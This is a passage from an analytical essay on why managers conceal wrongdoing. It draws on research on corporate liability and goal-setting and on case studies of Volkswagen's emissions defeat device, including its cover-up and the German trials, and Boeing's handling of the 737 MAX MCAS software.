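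They illustrate the two effects with a small example. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the authorities detect each offence with a probability of one in five, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the probability of detection rises to one in two. The company now expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring, so it is worse off even though there are two fewer offences. A bigger fine increases the loss. Monitoring adds $500,000 to the company's expected fines if each fine is $1 million, and $50 million if each fine is $100 million.

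With other numbers, the company would monitor, but still too little. Suppose that monitoring reduces the number of offenders from five to two and raises the probability of detection from one in five to one in three. The company's expected payment then falls from one fine to two-thirds of a fine. Under the usual rule of dividing the harm by the probability of detection, the fine is three times the harm from one offence. The company therefore saves an amount equal to the harm from one offence, although monitoring has prevented three. For the company to gain as much as society does, the fine would have to be nine times the harm. According to Arlen and Kraakman, fines above the usual level lead companies to spend too much on prevention and to produce too little.

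Whether the boiler maker's directors want an audit can depend on when it happens. If an audit finds the leak before the launch, the company can still disclose it, giving up $50 million to avoid an expected cost of $80 million, so the directors should welcome the audit. After a year of sales, the company is already liable for the concealment, and an audit that identifies the responsible manager also produces a file showing that the company knew. Directors who would have paid to find the leak before the launch may then prefer not to investigate.

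Employees can anticipate that a firm will be reluctant to look for misconduct for which it would be liable. Arlen and Kraakman point out that a stockbroker may know that his firm records his calls and still doubt that anyone will listen to them, especially if he knows that the firm would be liable for whatever it heard. Their analysis assumes that the company's monitoring policy serves its shareholders. Effective monitoring is even less likely where managers serve themselves, because they bear much of the burden of monitoring but do not pay the company's fines, and some of them may be the people an investigation would expose.

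Arlen and Kraakman propose making the penalty depend on whether the company monitored its staff, investigated suspicions and reported what it found. In the simplest version, a company that did all three owes nothing, so it loses nothing by finding an offence. But the courts then have to decide how much monitoring is enough, and a company that escapes all liability has less reason to correct subtler problems, such as a bonus scheme that rewards lying. Arlen and Kraakman therefore prefer a mixed rule, under which a company pays a substantial penalty even if it did all three, and a much larger one if it did not.

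American sentencing guidelines for organizations have offered reductions of this kind since 1991. Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, argues that the reductions are too small to offset the greater risk of detection. The percentage reductions are smallest for large companies whose managers were involved, the cases where prosecutors most need a company's help. She cites evidence that crimes at publicly traded companies lasted as long after the guidelines took effect as before. That fits her argument, although many other things affect how long a crime lasts.

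Hamdani and Klement find a similar problem with penalties harsh enough to put a firm out of business, as when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen fell apart after its conviction. They show that the threat of such a penalty may discourage monitoring inside professional firms rather than encourage it.

### How often managers' interests differ from the company's

This matters only if managers often gain from concealment that harms their employers. Arlen and Kraakman cite research by Cindy Alexander and Mark Cohen, who found that publicly traded companies were more likely to commit crimes when their managers owned less of the stock. This would be expected if managers weigh their own gains and losses, since a manager with a large stake shares the cost of a fine. If the crimes had generally profited the companies, managers with large stakes would have had more reason to commit them.

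Penalties on the firm seem to miss the manager mainly at large firms with many shareholders. More than 95% of the companies convicted in US federal courts between 1984 and 1988 were closely held, meaning that they had only a few shareholders, who often ran the business themselves. In such a company, the person who made the decision bears most of the fine. Small companies may simply be easier to convict, so the figure is weak evidence of who commits most corporate crime.

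The way a firm pays its managers can further weaken a fine's effect on their decisions. Arlen and Kraakman cite several studies in which certain corporate crimes were more common at companies that judged their managers on short-run profits. Basing pay on long-run profits would in principle make managers take account of a later fine, but this is hard to arrange when managers change jobs frequently.

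For *Corporate Ethics and Crime* (1983), the criminologist Marshall Clinard interviewed 64 retired middle managers from large American companies. They attributed violations mostly to top management and the pressure it put on those below, and less to competition or financial trouble. Retirement probably made them more candid, but they also had an obvious motive for blaming their superiors.

### Do targets make people lie?

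Clinard's interviews cannot show that targets cause misconduct, because companies that set demanding targets may differ from others in many ways. An experiment can come closer, since the researchers decide who gets a target. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) gave some participants a specific goal for solving anagrams and asked others to do their best. Participants could overstate how well they had done. Those who missed their goals were more likely to cheat than those trying to do their best, whether or not reaching the goal earned them money. The effect was particularly strong among those who had fallen just short.

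Gain and penalty can explain the near-miss result. Someone one word short of a goal can reach it with a small lie that is easy to excuse and hard to spot. A company creates the same temptation when it pays a bonus in full at the target and nothing below it. But the researchers could not control who came close, and those who did may have differed from the others in ability or determination. The near-miss result is therefore weaker evidence than the comparison between people with and without goals.

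An earlier version of the paper, *The Dark Side of Goal Setting*, also reports eight studies in which people read about someone and rated how likely that person was to behave unethically. They rated unethical behavior as more likely when the person had missed a goal than when the person had met one or was just trying to do their best. These ratings measure what people expect of others, so the anagram experiment is better evidence of how people behave.

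People cheated even when they earned nothing by it, which a simple version of manager-level calculation does not easily explain. They seem to have valued reaching the goal for its own sake. We can count that satisfaction as part of *g*, but then cutting the bonus will not remove the temptation. *Motivated to disengage* criticizes earlier research for assuming that employees cheat mainly to obtain the rewards attached to a goal. It emphasizes moral disengagement, in which people persuade themselves that their usual standards do not apply. This is close to the rationalization that Ashforth and Anand describe, and a manager who has persuaded himself in this way may give little thought to the penalty.

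Companies usually set one target after another. In a 2014 experiment, David Welsh and Lisa Ordóñez tested the effect of consecutive difficult goals. According to the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Do aggressive goals drive unethical behavior?* (2016), the goals increased effort at first, but pursuing such goals often leaves people drained and less able to control themselves. Welsh and Ordóñez linked this exhaustion to unethical behaviour. Their explanation is open to doubt, because psychologists have had trouble reproducing the finding that self-control runs down with use. In 2016, Martin Hagger and colleagues published a replication attempt by 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants, which found an effect close to zero. Repeated goals could still encourage cheating for some other reason.

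Overstating a puzzle score in a laboratory is very different from hiding a leaking valve. The participant lies about his own work, for a few dollars or nothing, and nobody gets hurt. He has little reason to fear detection, so the experiment cannot show whether a larger or more certain penalty would have stopped him. He has no colleagues who might report him and no employer who would pay the fine. His lie is a false statement, which is only one form of concealment. Experiments with anagrams cannot show whether a target makes people more willing to invent a result than to withhold one.

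Giving up targets could also lower companies' performance. Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009), in *Goals Gone Wild*, accept that hundreds of studies show specific, challenging goals improving performance, but argue that researchers have overstated the benefits and largely ignored the harm. IZA World of Labor's *Goal setting and worker motivation* finds that goals work best in simple jobs where output is easy to count and workers have few opportunities to misbehave. In more complex work, goals are harder to set well and can lower quality. Getting a safe boiler ready for sale is complex work, and a launch date measures only part of it.

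### Evidence from workplaces

A scandal that emerged in 2014 at the US Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, shows what can happen when a target measures the wrong thing. Leaders under pressure to meet an aggressive goal for waiting lists had created a fake list that met it, which concealed how long patients were really waiting. This is a single case that became known because it went wrong, so it cannot show how often targets have this effect.

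Stock analysts publish forecasts of each company's profits, and managers try hard not to miss them. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel (2017) compared these forecasts with injury records from the US workplace safety regulator for a large number of companies. Companies that met or just beat the forecast had higher injury rates than those that missed it or beat it comfortably. They also showed signs of heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending.

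A surge in orders, which would raise both profits and accidents, is unlikely to explain this, because companies that beat the forecast comfortably should then have had many injuries too. The link was also stronger where unions had less of a presence, which suggests that managers pushed harder where workers could resist less. The records come from the employers themselves, so if managers under pressure also left some injuries out, the true difference is larger than Caskey and Ozel found. They did not test for that, so their study is evidence that earnings pressure affects safety, and only indirectly that it affects honesty.

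Aneesh Raghunandan (2021), in *Financial Misconduct and Employee Mistreatment*, found a similar pattern in wage theft, paying workers less than the law requires. It was more common when companies had just met or beaten their earnings targets. It was also more common when executives' personal liability for it had decreased. The second finding bears directly on the head of quality's decision because it concerns what executives themselves stood to lose, apart from any penalty on the company. Wage theft is a different offence from hiding a product fault, but it too tends to last only as long as its victims do not find out.

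## Who decided to conceal at Volkswagen, and under what pressure?

Court papers in the Volkswagen case describe several decisions by managers to hide something, along with the objections engineers raised and the answers they got. Injury records and anagram scores cannot show decisions like these.

Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with software that recognized emissions tests. American regulators measure a car's exhaust in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. When the software detected such a sequence, it ran the emissions controls in full, and the car met the limit for nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs. On the road it cut the controls back, and the car sometimes emitted 35 times the limit. Under American law, such software is a *defeat device*. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does not certify cars that have one, and a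 manufacturer cannot sell a car without a certificate. Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen and its subsidiaries sold about 585,000 of these cars in the United States.

The most detailed record of how this happened is a statement of facts attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, which Volkswagen signed in January 2017. The company admitted conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements, and accepted a criminal fine of $2.8 billion. It also promised not to contradict the statement, which is therefore strong evidence against the company but weaker evidence about who was responsible. According to the BBC's *VW papers shed light on emissions scandal*, the statement draws heavily on an investigation that Volkswagen commissioned from the law firm Jones Day. The statement identifies six "supervisors" by letter, all of them below the group's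 Management Board, and leaves open what the board knew.

### A car that had to be clean, cheap and popular

In 2005 Volkswagen decided on a major campaign to sell diesel cars in the United States, according to its March 2016 statement, published by Automotive World as *Volkswagen considers shareholder lawsuit to be without merit*. The company wanted a new engine that performed well and cost little to produce. The strictest American standard allowed 31 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, about a sixth of the European limit. Reducing nitrogen oxides usually makes something else worse, such as carbon dioxide emissions.

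By 2006 the supervisors in charge of the engine had realized they could not both meet the limit and attract enough American buyers. Volkswagen's chairman, Hans Dieter Pötsch, later described the problem differently, telling reporters that the engineers "quite simply could not find a way to meet the tougher" standards (Automotive Fleet, *VW Diesel Scandal Result of 'Chain of Mistakes'*, 2015).

The obstacle to meeting the standard was at least partly commercial, though Pötsch's version makes the standard sound out of reach. Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, was developing a larger diesel engine that cleaned its exhaust with a urea solution called AdBlue. Injecting enough of it on the road would have required more frequent services and a bigger tank, which would have taken up boot space. Audi's engineers programmed the cars to inject less when nobody was testing them. Volkswagen likewise said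 in its 2016 statement that the people who altered the software for the smaller engine were trying to solve the problem "within the timeframe and budget" of the project.

### The decision to cheat

Volkswagen's engineers borrowed the idea of a defeat device from Audi. On 17 May 2006, one of them described Audi's software in an email to colleagues. He warned that it was "pure" cycle-beating, meaning it served only to defeat the test, and that they could not use it in that form for the American project. A supervisor in the engine department authorized engineers to use a defeat device anyway.

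That autumn, lower-level engineers objected that the device was improper. Their immediate superiors backed them and took the matter to the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand. In November, after staff explained to him what the software did, he decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. His successor chaired another contentious meeting on 5 October 2007 and also let the project continue, although he knew that the cars could pass American tests only with the device. Six weeks later he emailed colleagues photographs of himself with California's governor at an event where he had promoted the cars as "green diesel".

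Normalized deviance, in which nobody sees a violation, does not fit these meetings. Engineers saw a violation and reported it, and the manager who told his staff not to get caught knew they were doing something wrong.

The evidence that Volkswagen as a company calculated the risk is also thin. The plea agreement contains no estimate from 2006 of the chance of detection or the likely fine, and the people who decided ran departments, not the company. Volkswagen says the change was small enough to escape senior managers' notice because engineers altered only a few of about 15,000 algorithms, stayed within the software budget and did not need to involve their superiors. The company had an interest in saying so, since it was defending its board against shareholders, but the claim is plausible. A bigger tank would have affected the car's design and price, and someone senior would have had to approve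 it. A few lines of code could stay inside one department, where structural secrecy would help hide deliberate wrongdoing.

Calculation by individual managers best fits the origin of the fraud, though the evidence is incomplete. The supervisors had a project to deliver and did not stay in their posts for long. The man who decided to go ahead in November 2006 had left his post by the end of the following April, before the first cars went on sale. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Second Superseding Indictment* alleges that the managers it charged wanted to enrich both Volkswagen and themselves. According to cash.ch's *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten*, German prosecutors in a later trial allege that the accused sought high profits for the company in order to benefit through salaries and bonuses. Neither allegation comes with figures for what any manager stood to gain.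 It is also unclear whether the device looked like a bad risk for the company in 2006, so the managers may have served its interests as well as their own.

### Repairing the device

In 2012, exhaust parts began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained parts not built for it. In July they explained this separately to the new head of engine development and to a supervisor responsible for quality and product safety. Both supervisors told the engineers to destroy the document they had used to explain how the software worked.

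The engineers then improved the device so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when they recognized a test. To recognize tests more reliably, the software also checked the angle of the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is on rollers. Some employees again expressed concern and asked their superiors to decide, and the head of engine development approved the feature in April 2013. Volkswagen put it into new cars and, during maintenance, into cars it had already sold. Employees told customers and regulators that the update was meant to improve the cars.

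This phase of the fraud comes closest to the process Ashforth and Anand describe, in which a corrupt act becomes routine for people who did not start it. The new head of engine development had joined only in October 2011 and inherited the device. His engineers treated its failure as an ordinary fault, with a root cause and a repair. According to the indictment, managers also gave it harmless-sounding names, including "acoustic function" and "switch logic", but they called it "cycle beating" too. The order to destroy the document also suggests that the two supervisors knew how it would look to an outsider.

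The people who first approved the device were mostly not those who later hid it from regulators:

| Supervisor | Time in post | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Head of engine development, Volkswagen brand | May 2005 – April 2007 | Went ahead with the device, November 2006 |
| His successor | May 2007 – March 2011 | Went ahead again, October 2007 |
| Supervisor in the same department | 2003 – December 2012 | Authorized engineers to use the device, 2006 |
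| Later head of engine development, then of all development for the brand | October 2011 – September 2015 | Had a document destroyed, 2012; approved the steering-wheel feature, 2013; hid the device, 2014–15 |
| Supervisor for quality and product safety | 2007 – October 2014 | Had a document destroyed, 2012; hid the device, 2014 |
| Head of engine development | From October 2013 | Hid the device, 2014–15 |

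### Lying to the regulators

In March 2014, Volkswagen employees learned that researchers at West Virginia University had tested three diesel cars on the road. Two were Volkswagens, which had emitted up to about 40 times the test limit for nitrogen oxide. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), working with the EPA, began asking the company why, and its questions became more specific over time.

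Engineers formed a task force to prepare answers. The last three supervisors in the table and others decided to conceal the device while appearing to cooperate. On 28 April 2014, members of the task force showed the quality supervisor what discovery could cost, including what the plea agreement describes as substantial fines for each car. In October, employees told CARB that the discrepancy came from driving patterns and technical problems. Over the following months, the company offered one repair after another without mentioning the cause.

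The regulators then threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On 18 August 2015, two of the supervisors and others approved a script for a meeting with CARB the next day that kept the defeat device secret so that Volkswagen could get the new cars approved. At the meeting, an employee disobeyed and told CARB that some cars treated their emissions differently on the road than in tests. Volkswagen admitted the defeat device on 3 September, and the EPA made the violation public on 18 September. On 2 November, Volkswagen was still denying that Audi's larger engine contained any forbidden software, but Audi admitted to the EPA later that month that it did.

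The cover-up was deliberate. The record shows that the supervisors knew fines were possible and wanted approval for the 2016 models. By then the company had already broken the law and sold most of the cars, which changes the deterrence condition. Suppose confessing costs the company *F* for certain, while lying costs the same *F* with probability *p*. Lying then saves (1 − *p*)*F* on average, so a bigger fine increases the saving. With a 50% chance of detection, lying saves an average of $50 million if the fine is $100 million, and $5 billion if it is $10 billion. A legislature can avoid this only by fining companies less if they confess or more if they lie.

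Unlike a fine, the threat to withhold certificates did not depend on proof. If Volkswagen failed to explain the emissions, it would lose a year's sales, even if CARB never found the software. The admission followed within weeks, which suggests that the threat mattered, although the employee who disobeyed may have compelled the company to make it.

The prospect of punishment led to more concealment. In late August 2015 an in-house lawyer told engineers that an order to preserve documents was coming and that they should check what they had. Several took this as a hint to delete files. About 40 employees at Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents, and at least two asked an outside engineering firm to do the same. One supervisor obtained a hard drive that held other supervisors' emails and later asked his assistant to throw it away. The employees wanted to protect both the company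 and themselves, and it is impossible to say which motive was stronger. Volkswagen later recovered many of the files and reported the deletions. By January 2017 it had dismissed six people over the fraud, suspended eight and disciplined three others.

### The fine that Volkswagen says it expected

Shareholders sued Volkswagen for telling them about the problem too late. In its defence, the company said it had expected the matter to involve about 500,000 cars and fines ranging from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. It pointed to the largest American fine until then, the $100 million penalty in the EPA's *Hyundai and Kia Clean Air Act Settlement* (2014), which covered about 1.1 million cars and came to $91 a car. At that rate, Volkswagen would have paid about $45 million for 500,000 cars. The press later reported a possible maximum of $18 billion, or $36,000 a car.

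Volkswagen's lawyers repeated the argument in a 300-page submission, writing that American authorities had never punished earlier defeat devices in a "draconian" way. According to Zee Business' *Volkswagen tells court it did not break rules over "dieselgate" disclosure*, people close to the company said Volkswagen had expected fines and refits to cost a total of no more than €300 million. That is €600 a car. A manufacturer that gained more than this per car by cheating would cheat even if it were certain to get caught. Volkswagen eventually paid more than $20 billion in penalties and compensation in the United States, or at least $34,000 a car.

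The dates do not support the idea that the managers who chose the device shared this expectation. If they had, the case would be a textbook example of a penalty set too low. The EPA announced the Hyundai and Kia settlement in November 2014, eight years after the decision to use the device and several months after the decision to hide it from CARB. Volkswagen says that the American law firm Kirkland & Ellis reviewed comparable cases and also foresaw only modest costs, but the company did not hire the firm until the summer of 2015. Earlier cases might have given the supervisors a similar impression in 2006, but none of the court papers show that anyone looked at them.

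Hyundai and Kia were also a poor comparison. According to Courthouse News, the two companies had allegedly chosen favourable test results instead of averages, and they had started to correct their figures and reimburse customers two years before they settled. They had not built a device to deceive the regulator. *This is Why Volkswagen Won't Pay $18 Billion* (2015), a post on the car blog The Truth About Cars, applied the EPA's penalty worksheet to Volkswagen a week after the news broke and arrived at a fine about $3.15 billion higher than Hyundai and Kia's. This was a rough estimate by outsiders, but Volkswagen's lawyers could have made a similar one.

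Volkswagen's claim is most useful for explaining why it also kept the device from its shareholders. The company admitted to the regulators on 3 September 2015 that the device existed, but told shareholders nothing until 22 September. It says it waited because it thought the cost would be too small to affect the share price. The people who spoke to reporters said the company would have considered an earlier announcement if it had expected a cost of €1 billion or more. If that is true, Volkswagen's leaders did compare an expected penalty with a threshold, and they kept quiet because the penalty looked small. Volkswagen maintains that it met its duties to investors.

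### A culture of tolerance, or of fear?

Volkswagen presented its own explanation on 10 December 2015. DW's *VW releases internal probe findings* (2015) reports that the chief executive, Matthias Müller, blamed individual misconduct, flawed processes and a willingness in some departments to ignore rules. Pötsch spoke of an "unbroken chain of mistakes". According to The Irish Times' *VW emissions scandal caused by 'chain of mistakes'*, he found the tolerance of rule-breaking the hardest part to accept. But the company maintained that a small group had started the cheating without involving top management.

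A press column carried by Talking Biz News called this talk of processes and mindsets "feeble" and compared it to bankers' excuses. Volkswagen had not named the culprits or hinted at how senior they were. The criticism is fair, and "mistakes" was an odd word for what the company would admit a year later was a conspiracy. The two parts of the explanation also fit together badly, because if whole departments tolerated rule-breaking, the people who ran them bore some responsibility.

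Still, the company may have been right that rule-breaking was tolerated. Audi already had similar software, and when employees objected in 2006, 2007 and 2013, a supervisor approved the device each time. People who expect their superiors to side with rule-breakers may stop objecting, even if they never come to think the practice is acceptable.

Many observers have also blamed a fear of reporting failure. Soon after the scandal broke, Bernd Osterloh, who led Volkswagen's works council, called for a climate in which employees could discuss problems openly with their superiors. But the engineers who worked on the device told their superiors about problems several times. Fear could have mattered more one level up, if the department heads were afraid to tell the board that they could not deliver the American diesel as planned. That would fit the company's claim that the board did not know, but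 it is a guess, because the plea agreement does not cover what the department heads told the board.

### The verdicts in Braunschweig

American courts were the first to imprison people for the fraud. In 2017 they sentenced James Liang, an engineer who had helped develop the device, to 40 months. They sentenced Oliver Schmidt, who had managed Volkswagen's environmental office in Michigan, to seven years. Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States, so the more senior managers could expect to be tried only at home.

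On 26 May 2025, after a trial that lasted nearly four years and included 175 days of hearings, the regional court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers of fraud. Jens Hadler, head of diesel-engine development from 2007 to 2011 according to Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025), was sentenced to four and a half years in prison, more than prosecutors had requested. Hanno Jelden, the former head of drive electronics, received two years and seven months. Heinz-Jakob Neusser, once the brand's head of development, received a suspended sentence of one year and three months. Hadler's post and dates match those the indictment gives for the supervisor who let the project continue in October 2007, and Neusser's match those it gives for the supervisor who approved the steering-wheel feature.

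The fourth man, a former head of department, received a suspended sentence of one year and ten months. According to the news agency dpa's *Urteil zur Dieselaffäre* (2025), he was the first Volkswagen employee to admit the fraud to the American authorities, so he is probably the one who ignored the script in August 2015. His sentence was longer than Neusser's, although Neusser had outranked him. The two men may have taken part for different lengths of time, but the outcome is unlikely to encourage other employees in his position to speak up.

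The court found that each man had taken part in an organized fraud from the time he knew about the software, and it put the damage at about €2.1 billion. The presiding judge, Christian Schütz, said the four were not solely responsible. Many people had divided the work of developing the engines in a very hierarchical system, and nobody had planned to remove the software. Others had played key roles, and prosecutors had not charged all of them. Schütz also said that some witnesses had deliberately given false or vague evidence, partly because they were involved themselves. Prosecutors have since opened more than 30 cases over false testimony in the Braunschweig trials.

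The four men consider themselves scapegoats. According to heise online's *Emissions fraud*, the engineers said that people above them had imposed the manipulation despite their objections. Their managers replied that they had told staff to solve "problems" but had never insisted that they do it illegally. In dpa's account of the closing statements, *Emotionale Schlussworte im Betrugsprozess zur Dieselaffäre* (2025), it was one side's word against the other's. The plea agreement supports the engineers on one point, confirming that staff objected and that supervisors overruled them. If the managers' version is also partly true, it shows how a superior who demands a solution without asking how it works can get his car and later say that he knew nothing.

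The defence appealed, and the verdict was still not final in late November 2026, according to dpa's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess*. By then the same court was hearing four other trials. The newest had opened on 24 November against six former managers and employees, whom prosecutors had charged in 2021, and hearings were planned until December 2028. The most senior person with a final conviction is Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi, who received a suspended sentence of one year and nine months in 2023 and had to pay €1.1 million. The first verdict in Braunschweig came more than 18 years after the November 2006 meeting. A manager who discounts future losses even slightly would have given such a distant punishment little weight.

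Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive from 2007 until he resigned in September 2015, has not received a verdict. The court separated his case from the others in 2021 because of his health. His trial began in September 2024, but the court suspended it the next month after he had an accident. *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal* (Connor, 2025) reports the prosecutors' claim that Winterkorn knew about the illegal software by May 2014. On 23 May 2014, staff put a memo about the West Virginia study in his weekend mail, and Volkswagen says there is no record of whether he read it. Winterkorn denies responsibility and has called himself a victim of his employees. By late November 2026 the court had provisionally discontinued the case because he was unfit to stand trial, and it was unclear whether it would ever resume.

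## What did schedule pressure do at Boeing?

Boeing employees played down a piece of flight-control software in small steps, many of them lawful. No one at Boeing is known to have given an order like that of the Volkswagen manager who knew his company's software was improper and told his staff not to get caught. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

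The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest account of how Boeing got the aircraft approved. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after collecting an estimated 600,000 pages of records and doing two dozen interviews. It came out before January 2024, when a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight and the accident drew attention to the factory that had built the plane.

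### The software behind both crashes

In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient rival to the 737, and Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft. It put larger engines on the 737 instead, mounting them higher and further forward because the old design sat too low for them. When the nose was already at a steep angle to the oncoming air, thrust from these engines pushed it up further, which could cause a stall, in which the wings lose lift. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically moved part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure this angle, although each aircraft had two. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit on how far it could move the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. On both flights that crashed, a sensor gave false readings,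 and MCAS kept forcing the nose down until the pilots could not recover. It did so more than 20 times on the Indonesian flight.

### How a sales promise became a design rule

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides how much training pilots need before they move from one version of an aircraft to the next. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to need no more than Level B training, the second of five levels, to fly the 737 MAX. They could complete it on a computer, which would save airlines the cost of simulator sessions. Boeing had promised its first American customer, Southwest Airlines, a discount of at least $1 million on every MAX if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy 191 more, so a simulator requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

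Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that Level B was "a design objective". In May 2013 he sent senior colleagues a list of open risks, including the risk that adding MCAS might increase the training pilots needed. The same year, an engineer proposed giving the MAX a synthetic airspeed indicator, as on Boeing's newer 787, which calculates an airspeed to check against the measured one. Managers rejected the idea because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training.

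In July 2014 Boeing announced that pilots of the previous 737 would not need a simulator course. The FAA was still questioning that assumption and did not provisionally accept it until August 2016. By early 2015 Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, was warning Teal and others that a simulator requirement would be "unrecoverable" for some customers, because there were too few simulators. Boeing had first treated the lack of a simulator course as a selling point, but now each change to the aircraft had to avoid making one necessary.

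Time pressure was easier to see. Managers of the MAX programme kept a clock in their conference room that counted down to the aircraft's first power-up and first flight. Keith Leverkuhn, the programme's head, called it an "excitement generator". After the first flight in 2016, Boeing gave Teal restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule. In 2012, to save money, the company had also cut 2,000 hours of regression testing (checks that changes have not broken something that used to work) on the aircraft's electronics.

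The countdown clock is weak evidence by itself, because most big engineering projects have countdowns to milestones and Leverkuhn said staff also had to be thorough. The rejected airspeed indicator is better evidence, because in that case commercial pressure changed what Boeing built.

### What to call MCAS

In May 2013 a group of Boeing employees opened an entry about the name MCAS in a compliance database. They wrote that "every new buzzword" cost Boeing and the airlines money, because it meant changing manuals and training. According to an email summarizing their discussion, emphasizing MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". They agreed to keep using the name inside the company and to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older system that also adjusted the tail.

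Boeing told the committee in September 2020 that it had not hidden MCAS. Its employees had named the system to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers over many years, and had called it new. The committee accepted that Boeing had provided such information and that calling MCAS part of Speed Trim was technically accurate. But a joint review by aviation authorities from several countries found that details of MCAS had reached separate FAA groups in fragments. The reviewers thought the FAA would probably have examined the system more closely if its technical staff had fully understood it. The certification process produced 88 papers on particular issues with the MAX, and none was specifically about MCAS.

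Volkswagen gave the Californian regulator false answers, whereas Boeing's employees had agreed on a true description that made the software sound routine, so it is hard to say which rule they broke, if any. They were certainly calculating, because they had compared the cost of two ways of describing it. But nothing in the minutes suggests that they thought they were breaking a rule or considered a penalty.

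### The test that Boeing did not share

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no evidence that the company told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots. Boeing said that no rule required it to share these documents with the FAA.

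The result looks less alarming in the internal documents than in the committee's account. The documents give a typical reaction time of about four seconds, in line with the FAA's assumption, and describe ten seconds as the slow case. An engineer could have found that reassuring, but someone should still have asked how many airline pilots would be slow, especially if they had never heard of MCAS.

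Other employees raised concerns about MCAS but got poor answers. In December 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor. In June 2016, after the software had worked against a pilot during a test flight, an engineer asked whether its repeated activation was a safety issue. "I don't think this is safety," a colleague replied, while admitting that a pilot who fought the software could end up with the aircraft badly out of balance. Another employee wrote that MCAS would shut down immediately if the sensor data were faulty, but it did not do so on the two flights that crashed.

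These exchanges resemble NASA's handling of the O-rings more than Volkswagen's of its defeat device. People pointed out a danger, colleagues explained it away, and work went on. Teal said that when he approved the stronger version of MCAS in March 2016, he did not know that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond. If that is true, structural secrecy kept the facts from one of the two people who approved the change, but Teal is not a neutral witness.

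The committee argued that the test showed the need for a duty to disclose such results. In December 2020 Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about new aircraft.

### Employees who act for the regulator

The FAA authorizes some of a manufacturer's employees to do much of the work of checking a new aircraft on its behalf. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing. These authorized representatives are supposed to put the FAA's interests first, but Boeing pays them and decides whether to promote them.

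One representative approved the 2013 plan for describing MCAS. At least four knew about the ten-second test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. The employee who asked about the single sensor in 2015 was also a representative, and in 2016 another raised concerns about faulty readings. Both shared their doubts with colleagues at Boeing but not with the FAA. The committee acknowledged that not all of these omissions broke the FAA's rules.

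In 2016 Boeing surveyed its representatives, and a whistleblower later gave the committee the results. Among those who replied, 39% perceived "undue pressure", and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The true share who feared consequences could be higher, because some may have hidden this from their employer, or lower, because people with a complaint may have been more likely to reply. The figures do not show how many representatives approved something they should have rejected.

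A representative who reports a doubt may suffer for it in his next salary review, while silence will probably never hurt him, because most doubts do not end in a crash. The FAA did little to change this. According to the US Government Accountability Office, enforcement actions by the FAA's certification office fell by 90% between 2012 and 2019, as the agency came to prefer counselling and training. In November 2018 the FAA opened a formal action over pressure on Boeing's representatives. Boeing asked for three extensions before it answered, and the FAA did not accept the answer. In February 2021 Boeing paid $1.21 million to settle two FAA cases, one of which concerned such pressure.

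Boeing's delivery schedule also affected FAA managers. Boeing stopped fitting the copper foil that protected the 787's fuel tanks from lightning, and built about 40 sets of wings without it before the FAA approved the change. On 22 February 2019, the FAA office that oversees Boeing rejected the change. Boeing appealed, and a week later FAA managers overturned the decision. One FAA official told committee staff he thought Boeing had built the wings first so that it could plead a tight schedule and heavy losses. The FAA's head of aviation safety saw nothing wrong with building them early, because a manufacturer may build what it likes at its own financial risk as long as it delivers only what the FAA has approved. In a draft survey of FAA safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry.

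### The alert that did not work

Boeing had a clearer duty over another fault. The MAX was supposed to warn its pilots when the two sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing complained to its supplier that the alert did not work on most of the aircraft, because the software made it depend on an optional display. The FAA did not consider the alert necessary for safety, but it was part of the approved design, so it had to work on every aircraft.

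Boeing decided to postpone the repair until 2020, when it planned to introduce another version of the MAX, and an authorized representative agreed. Employees prepared a notice to the airlines, but Boeing never sent it. The company also gave the Indonesian airline Lion Air a manual that described the alert as if it worked. By the time one of Lion Air's planes crashed, Boeing had knowingly delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault.

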